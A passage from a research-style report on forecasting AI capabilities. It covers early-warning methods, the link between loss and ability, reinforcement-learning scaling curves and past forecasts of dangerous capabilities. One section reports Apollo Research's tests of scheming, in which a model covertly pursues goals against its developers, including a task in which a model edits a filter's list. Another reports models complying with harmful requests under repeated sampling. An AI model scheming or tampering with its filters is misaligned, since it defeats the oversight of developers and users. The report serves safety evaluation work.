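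The previous-token head also formed before copying began in public checkpoints from three model families, with models of up to about a billion parameters. These checkpoints can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because each configuration has only one run. All five Pythia runs examined had the same batch size and text length, and they began copying at about the same point, as Aoyama's equation would predict.

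### Why a dangerous skill is harder

Howe knew what to look for because other researchers had already found the mechanism in finished models. Nobody has done this for a skill such as planning a cyberattack, which probably depends on many mechanisms working together. If no model has the skill yet, there is no finished mechanism to study. Even a sudden improvement may have no sudden internal cause. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads changed gradually and only their combined effect was sudden. They also warn that in nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings, researchers found the signal after they knew when the ability appeared.

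A developer also needs runs in which the skill can't form, to measure how often the method gives false alarms. Such runs are expensive but possible. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, so they could be used for this test.

The timing may also be very different. Induction heads form within the first 0.1% of a pretraining run as long as Olmo's, and nobody knows whether Howe's proportion holds for anything that appears later. If it did, the warning for an ability that appeared on day 40 would come on about day 34. That would leave six days for a thorough examination, which can take two weeks.

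### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | How early it warns | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (Hu) | Automatic marking and answers that are hard to guess | 2.6 times less compute | 2.4 billion parameters |
| rBridge (Koh) | Worked solutions with token probabilities, and scores from an earlier large model | No earlier in training, but from a model 32 times smaller | 32 billion |
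| Expert-solution statistics (Patel) | Worked solutions and some early test scores | 18 times fewer training steps | 7 billion for forecasts, 70 billion for rankings |
| Fine-tuning (Snell) | Task examples and many short training runs | 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute | 13 billion, plus an untested forecast from 70 billion |
| Activation probes (Liu) | Early successes and failures, and the later checkpoint itself | No advance warning, but results in minutes | 32 billion |
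| Internal precursor (Howe) | A known mechanism and repeated runs, some unable to acquire the ability | About 15% of the training needed to reach the ability | Two-layer models |

Fine-tuning is the most practical of these methods for a dangerous skill on which the model still scores zero. It needs examples of the task but no knowledge of the mechanism, and Snell and colleagues tested it on models that had not yet begun to succeed. With the leads they found for MMLU and GSM8K, a developer could fine-tune a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through pretraining and get warning of an ability that would appear by the end. The lead for CommonsenseQA was shorter, so the developer would have to wait until just past halfway. Neither estimate accounts for the change in training data at midtraining.

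## How much ability is added after pretraining?

Fine-tuning a checkpoint can show what a model may be able to do by the end of pretraining, but developers post-train models before releasing them. Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 came from post-training.

Forecasting a finished model's abilities from its base model is like forecasting adults' achievements from a test they took before starting school. If every child got the same schooling, the test could rank them well, though it couldn't predict how much they would learn. If some got two years of school and others got twelve, even the ranking would be unreliable. Suppose base models' abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, and post-training adds an amount unrelated to the base model's ability. If that amount has a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation between base and finished models' abilities is 5/√(5²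 + 2²), or 0.93. If it has a standard deviation of 8, the correlation is 0.53.

The amount of training models receive after pretraining has varied in practice. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies, after years of scaling up pretraining, began applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models. This produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

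### The losses OpenAI published

The table gives some of the losses Pachocki published in November 2026. Two of the figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's reply, and the rest come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token.

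| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.904 | 40% | GPT-4o |
| 0.876 | 42% | GPT-4.5 |
| 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | "Further transformative capabilities" expected |

The last row is a forecast that Pachocki extrapolated from recent progress. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he admits that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who made the same point more sharply when he said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI linked a loss of 0.76 to mathematical ability only after a model with that loss had produced the results.

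The loss alone can't explain the mathematics, either. Overfeed.news notes that OpenAI acknowledges written-out reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. A model with a loss of 0.76 but no training in long reasoning might have produced nothing remarkable. Pachocki thinks other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Similarly, Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects the model to tools and files) lets it apply that knowledge.

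Whether post-training creates an ability or only brings it out makes little difference to a forecaster, because either way the finished model shows it when the base model doesn't.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and examples of models whose losses and abilities don't match. He measured ability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. The table lists the figures oaoage reports from his reply beside the public scores from Epoch AI, the research group that created the index. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

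| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

The two sets of scores agree to within two points, although Anthropic also uses internal benchmarks, so the pattern doesn't depend on the company's choice of tests.

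Suppose a forecaster had known the losses and Anthropic's scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. The model underlying o3 has a loss only 0.002 below GPT-4o's, so the forecaster would have predicted a score of 127.7 for o3. It actually scored 149, about 21 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the best available models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the error is equivalent to about 18 months of progress.

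GPT-4.5 shows the error in the other direction. A forecaster ranking by loss would have placed it above o3, because its loss was clearly lower, but it scored 12 points lower.

Kaplan chose these examples to argue that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit on AI development, so they aren't a random sample. The four OpenAI models also cover a very narrow range of loss, which weakens any correlation between loss and ability. The examples prove that models with equal loss can differ greatly in ability, but they can't show how often this happens.

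The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner case because it built several versions on one base model. On Epoch AI's scale, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. R1, which added large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 139.7 a month later, and an updated R1 scored 142.0 in May 2025. Post-training and longer reasoning alone therefore added about nine points in five months, while the frontier usually gains about six in that time. Nobody could have forecast this gain from the base model's pretraining loss, which was the same for every version.

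OpenAI's largest gains took longer. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses but score 126.2 and 153.3 on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, according to thezvi, and they score 137.6 and 158.7.

### Why did loss start falling faster in 2026?

The loss of OpenAI's models changed little for almost three years after GPT-4, then began to drop quickly. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted the published losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

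The fit leaves out OpenAI's most recent model, which the company has not released. The slow rate is also an average over an uneven period, since most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data include only 13 models, and a few of them determine the slope of the steep part, so its exact slope is unreliable.

The measurement may be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and although thezvi doubts this, he concedes that it is possible and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Suppose the new one divides the same code into 3% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91/0.97, or 0.938, because the same total error is shared among fewer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the published figures would understate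 the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o by almost 0.03. Part of the flat stretch before 2026 would then be an artefact, and the later acceleration would be less dramatic than it looks. But a tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain the rapid fall after February 2026.

The fall may also reflect OpenAI's history. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the fall is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should slow once the backlog is used up. gw calls this the explanation that any alternative must improve on and criticises METR for leaving it out.

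Anthropic's data offers some evidence that the fall isn't confined to OpenAI. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's loss curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. But a single model doesn't establish a trend, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

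### Did ability speed up as well?

On Epoch AI's capability scale, OpenAI's main models went from 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That is about 13 points a year, almost exactly the rate since late 2024. If loss determined ability, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should have made these scores rise much faster. The margins of error are around three points either way, so the scores are consistent with a moderate acceleration, but not with one close to sevenfold.

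On 5 December 2026, METR researchers suggested a possible reason why loss departs from its trend while ECI and another composite score do not. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it checked less thoroughly than its usual reports.

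Suppose one model predicts each token slightly better but gains little from longer reasoning, while another predicts each token less well but keeps improving over a hundred pages of reasoning. The first has lower loss, because loss is measured one token at a time, but the second has the advantage on a benchmark that allows long answers. To predict ability from loss, forecasters may therefore also need to predict how much each model gains from longer reasoning.

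*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes that the blogger still adds to, points out that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its speed also roughly doubled. Epoch AI's scores fit this description fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to November 2025, then by about 23 points a year until June 2026.

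Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help develop new models. nostalgebraist suggests instead that large-scale reinforcement learning produced its gains later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. But OpenAI's 2024 acceleration came while its pretraining loss was barely changing, so a forecaster watching only loss would have missed it.

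### How fast does ability grow when loss stays the same?

Comparing pairs of models can't give a typical rate, so Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published in November 2026, used a larger sample. He collected 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then fitted this formula:

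ECI score = *a* + *b* × loss of the base model + *c* × release date

The constant *c* is the expected difference in score between two models with the same loss released a year apart. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Ability at a fixed loss therefore grew 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' scores, so loss is far more informative across this wide range of models than in Kaplan's examples.

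Ivanov avoided two of the problems with OpenAI's chart. He adjusted the losses so that they don't depend on the tokenizer, and he measured them on nine datasets of web text, code and other material, all written after the models' training data ends. Critics had objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, which recent models train on more than older ones did. Ivanov's main result was much the same whether he used code, web text or the other material.

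He also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. Restricting the analysis to a single lab could change the estimate considerably, though 52% always stayed within the margin of error. Release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better fine-tuning data, so he can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

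Ivanov doesn't know whether the figure holds for closed models such as OpenAI's. Companies that make open-weight models can train them on the outputs of stronger closed ones, which improves the finished model without lowering the base model's loss. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. But GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4 at almost the same loss, a gain of nearly 10 points a year. This is faster than Ivanov's estimate, but it includes the one-off switch to reasoning, which his sample excludes because every model in it already reasons.

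Forecasters can use this result as a rough correction. If a developer knows how its last generation of finished models scored at a given loss, and expects to release a new base model with the same loss a year later, it can add about seven points to the earlier score to predict the new model's score after post-training. Given the interval, the average gain could plausibly be anywhere from five to nine points. Individual models can differ from the average by much more, as o3 and GPT-4o did.

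### Why small differences can grow during reinforcement learning

A developer could do better than an average correction if the gains from reinforcement learning were predictable. In many methods, a checker scores several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns from the differences in their scores. If every attempt fails, there is no successful attempt to reinforce.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning. If it succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.6%, so it learns nothing from most problems of that difficulty. The chance rises to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to 81% at 10%. Two base models with success rates of 0.1% and 1% would both score near zero on an ordinary test, but the second would start to learn much sooner. Reinforcement learning can therefore turn a small difference between base models into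 a large one. Repeated sampling of the kind Hu's team used could reveal the small difference beforehand.

The checker's verdict also contains little information, whereas in pretraining every token provides a signal. A pass or a fail gives at most one bit, when both are equally likely. If the model succeeds one time in a thousand, the verdict gives about 0.01 bits on average. Progress in reinforcement learning therefore tends to be slow while successes are rare, faster when about half the attempts succeed, and slow again when few failures remain to learn from.

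### Forecasting the rest of a reinforcement-learning run

An S-shaped curve describes this pattern. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single chip. They fitted this formula to the share of held-out problems a model solved during reinforcement learning:

pass rate = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

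Here *R*₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins, *C* is the compute used so far and *A* is the ceiling the run approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" combines the best design choices from its experiments into a training recipe called ScaleRL. In the largest test, a performance curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The method also worked on a larger model when the curve was fitted to about the first third of its run.

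The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of a run, just as the floor is in a scaling law for loss. The two runs below follow the formula with invented constants. Both start at 30%, but the first has a ceiling of 60% and the second 80%.

| Thousands of GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 34.9% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 46.2% |
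| 50 | 55.0% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 57.3% | 70.0% |

No realistic measurement could distinguish the two runs after 4,000 GPU-hours, yet their final scores differ by almost 13 points. The difference is obvious after 50,000 GPU-hours. The published forecast covered only a doubling of compute, a small range compared with those over which scaling laws can predict loss.

Khatri and colleagues found that recipes have different ceilings, and that a recipe that leads early can finish behind. Allowing the model to write longer reasoning, for example, slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as how the training program averages its errors, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. A developer who compares recipes by their early results may therefore choose one with a lower ceiling.

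The forecasts covered new problems of the same kind as those in training, mostly mathematics. They don't show how reinforcement learning on mathematics affects an ability it never directly trains, such as finding flaws in software, and a dangerous ability may well arise this way. A developer also has to begin reinforcement learning before it can fit the curve, so it can't use the method on pretraining checkpoints, where an early warning would be most useful. The developer can post-train a copy of a checkpoint with its current recipe, but the result will probably underestimate the real model's abilities if the recipe improves before that model is ready.

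The length of the run also affects the finished model's ability, as the extra training behind Olmo 3.1 showed. Even with a curve that perfectly predicts ability at every training length, no one can forecast the finished model if the developer hasn't decided when to stop training.

### Thinking for longer

Ability can keep rising after training ends, because the same model can spend more computation on each answer. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one, a hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, accuracy rose about half as steeply with the computation used for reinforcement learning. If both trends continued, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would add about 30 points, and adding 60 points would take a ten-thousandfold increase.

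The gain from longer reasoning depends partly on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to use long reasoning well. A base model often can't do this, however many tokens it is allowed. A developer who lets an early checkpoint reason at length may therefore see no benefit and wrongly conclude that longer reasoning won't help the finished model either.

Newer models also use tokens more efficiently. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens. The same number of tokens would therefore allow two to five times as many attempts with GPT-5, each better on average.

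OpenAI also sold GPT-5 pro, a variant that thinks for longer and works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. It made 22% fewer major errors than GPT-5 with ordinary thinking, and outside experts preferred its answers 67.8% of the time. Its effect on ECI was negligible, but later "Pro" versions have gained more. Epoch AI's scores give these differences between each model and its Pro version:

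| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Three points equal about 11 weeks of progress at the frontier. The scores have margins of error of two to three points, so it isn't certain that the gain is growing. The ordinary versions already reason at length, so these gains understate the total contribution of thinking time.

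A composite score can also hide large gains from repeated attempts on tasks where answers are easy to check. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5% of attempts, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 92% of the time. The attacker needs no expertise to recognise the successful attempt, because the attack works. A forecast for such tasks has to specify how many attempts an attacker could make.

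### Tools and better prompts

A model's test score depends partly on the tools it can use. A model that must multiply large numbers by writing out each digit can fail where one with a calculator succeeds. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5 announcement that competition scores obtained with tools shouldn't be compared directly with scores obtained without them. A developer that tests a checkpoint without tools, and the finished product with a code interpreter, web search and several hours to work, can't tell how much of the improvement came from training.

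Early checkpoints often can't use tools. Operating a code interpreter requires writing commands in a fixed format, reading the results and correcting mistakes, skills a model learns mostly in post-training. A checkpoint may therefore gain nothing from a tool that will later make the finished model much stronger.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, using methods such as prompting, tools and further training. To measure how much training has improved a model, a developer should keep the prompts, tools and thinking time the same at every checkpoint. This gives a cleaner trend, but the scores understate what the model can do. To estimate what someone could do with the model, the developer should use the best elicitation methods available for each checkpoint. This gives more realistic scores, but the trend reflects improvements in both training and elicitation.

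Even the best methods available at release may soon be out of date, because users keep finding better prompts and building better software around a model, and anyone who has its parameters can train it further. A developer forecasting a model's greatest eventual capabilities therefore has to allow for methods that don't exist at the time of final testing.

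## Have early warnings of dangerous capabilities proved right?

Researchers can compare old forecasts with what later models did, but they have published only a few such comparisons for dangerous AI capabilities. They cannot yet test forecasts that depend on future elicitation methods.

### Simpler skills as a warning of scheming

Developers' safety frameworks often rely on precursor evaluations, which test a simpler skill thought to be needed for a dangerous one. If a model does well on the precursor, the developer looks more closely for the dangerous skill. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) assesses one set of these tests.

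The danger was scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, the researchers built tests of two precursor skills: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what people know. In one test of the first skill, a model had to write an email containing a particular word, notice that a filter was garbling the word, and edit the filter's list. In one test of the second, the model had to use a doctor's email about a baby's sex to order party supplies without letting the parent find out the sex. In December 2024, the researchers published tests of scheming itself.

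They later gave both sets to 22 models, running every test 100 times per model at three levels of difficulty. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting results on the easy scheming tests. The hard ones were useless or misleading, because they usually depended on a single unexpected insight, such as checking whether something had altered the model's own output. Even very capable models often missed it and scored zero, and a precursor test can't give early warning if it is harder than the dangerous task it is meant to precede.

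The researchers also looked for pairs of thresholds, one for precursor scores and one for scheming scores, that would have worked as an alarm, with no model below the first and above the second. The pairs that rarely missed a model were often trivial, with a scheming threshold as high as 0.85. With more useful pairs, some models passed the scheming threshold without reaching the precursor threshold. Apollo Research considers the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

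The evidence is weak, though, and the precursors may be better or worse predictors than it suggests. General ability correlated at 0.82 with the precursor scores but only 0.41 with the scheming scores. With 22 models, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. The scheming tests also mix ability with willingness, so if a model could scheme but didn't, a correct warning would look like a false alarm.

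The study gave the precursor and scheming tests to the same finished models, so it can't show whether one model's precursor score warns of scheming in the next model. The sample was also too small to establish a low miss rate. Even if five of the 22 models had crossed the scheming threshold and the precursor tests had caught all five, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 45%.

Apollo Research recommends testing for the dangerous capability directly wherever possible. This is good advice for a finished model, but it doesn't help with an early checkpoint that scores zero on the direct test.

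### A forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gave numerical forecasts of how capable the best AI agents would be about 11 months later. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks with many steps.

To make the forecast, the researchers first fitted a straight line to models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and extended it to later release dates. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into test scores. They chose this approach after comparing six methods on past results from 38 models. For two of the three tests, they made one forecast for models with basic tools and another for the best publicly known agents.

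SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, and Cybench contains 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench measures research engineering on a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 is a human expert's result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025. The closest comparison for basic tools is a February 2026 ranking reported in gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), in which every model had only a command line and a simple loop.

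| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, basic tools | 54% | 76.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, basic tools | 55% | No comparable result |
| Cybench, best agents | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, basic tools | 0.73 | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

One of the two SWE-bench forecasts was too high and the other was too low. Apollo Research expected better software to raise scores by 33 points, but the actual difference was about four. It had collected its data when such software mattered most. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that such software raised success rates on SWE-bench by almost 40% in late 2024, and that the gap later showed signs of closing. Apollo Research had also warned that its forecasts might be too low because nearly all its data came from models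 that predated long reasoning.

The forecasts of when models would reach 90% had mixed results. The forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench was around March 2026. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, so the date was nearly right. But the next-best model on that list scored 85%, so without Mythos Preview the forecast would have been too early.

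The forecast date for models with basic tools was January 2028. A model with a simple agent had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), so the forecast was at least 16 months late. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty, so some of the highest scores may reflect answers that models saw in training.

Human forecasters made similar errors. In a survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% on SWE-bench and 62% on Cybench. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows averages of 89.3% on SWE-bench from 12 people and 70.3% on Cybench from eight. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025. AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best score was 74.5%.

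All three forecasts overestimated models' programming ability, and the two surveys underestimated their hacking ability, the more dangerous skill. Some survey respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would report as well as what models could do. A few individuals did better on the hacking question, including three staff members named in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

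### Would OpenAI raise its danger levels?

Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether a model would cross a danger threshold. OpenAI rated its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, and the forecasters gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025.

| Area | Possible change | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
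| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |

OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, before anyone could score the forecast for it. The average squared error of the other three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Three outcomes are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but the largest error concerned the most serious danger. Epoch AI attributes that error to forecasters who doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons.

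Forecasters outside the safety field also generally underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Todd himself had forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had partly expected progress to slow to its pre-2024 pace, but it didn't.

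### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

A trend line can predict steady progress, but not a model that departs from the trend. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into a single score and fitted a straight line to results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

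UK AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months or faster. At that rate, seven extra months would make the tasks about 1.8 times as long. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards by this trend would have had them ready in November instead of April.

None of the forecasts described above predicted such a jump in cyber ability. Apollo Research came closest. It forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval starting in April 2026. Mythos Preview almost saturated Cybench that April, at the early edge of the interval.

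The jump was clearest in exploiting known flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but companies were also spending far more to look for them. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* is more cautious than Epoch AI, because some measures are consistent with both a model exactly on trend and one several months ahead. But Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network.

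An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview also gave too little warning. It scored very close to GPT-5.5, and some people used its results to argue that the alarm was exaggerated, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Epoch AI does not say how much training separated the two versions or whether they were tested with the same methods. The case still shows that a checkpoint can look only slightly ahead of trend when the later model is far ahead of trend.

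Anthropic's measurement shows how hard it is to tell a single jump from a faster trend. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the capability scores of its best models over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the second line began. The error bars for Mythos Preview were also large, because few of the tests were hard enough for it.

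A short interval between releases magnifies these errors. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model scores eight points more than one released two months earlier. The new slope is 48 points a year, or 3.2 times the old one. If the measured gain could be off by three points either way, the ratio could range from 2.0 to 4.4.

Later releases haven't resolved the question. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond the Preview, and in June Claude Mythos 5 improved only modestly on the Preview's cyber scores.

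### Forecasting rare harmful answers

Some dangers appear only when millions of people use a model. A harmful answer that comes up once in a million queries probably won't occur in a test of a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such behaviour from much smaller samples. Their method predicts how risk grows as a finished model is used more, so it doesn't forecast which abilities a model will gain during training.

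They first measured the probability that each query would produce the harmful behaviour, even if the model usually refused. They then used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. A forecaster can therefore ignore ordinary queries and study only the riskiest ones.

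They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and assumed that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern. In that pattern, the score exceeded by one query in *n* rises linearly with log *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the corresponding −log *p* by the same fraction. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extended it.

In this invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 queries and extrapolates to a million.

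| Riskiest query in | Chance of a harmful answer | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and so on. On these figures, a million queries would produce about 1.3 harmful answers, but an ordinary test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would produce none 99.9% of the time.

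Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average miss was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

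Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The method relies on future queries resembling those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much.

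Measuring small probabilities normally takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

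To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then gave each harmful answer less weight to correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives one 0.01% of the time. In 500 samples, the altered model produces about 100 harmful answers, each weighted by 0.01/20, or 0.0005. Adding the weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.01%, the correct probability. Sampling the original model 500 times would find a harmful answer only about 5% of the time. Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer. They also found that harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording isn't enough.

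### Simulating a release before it happens

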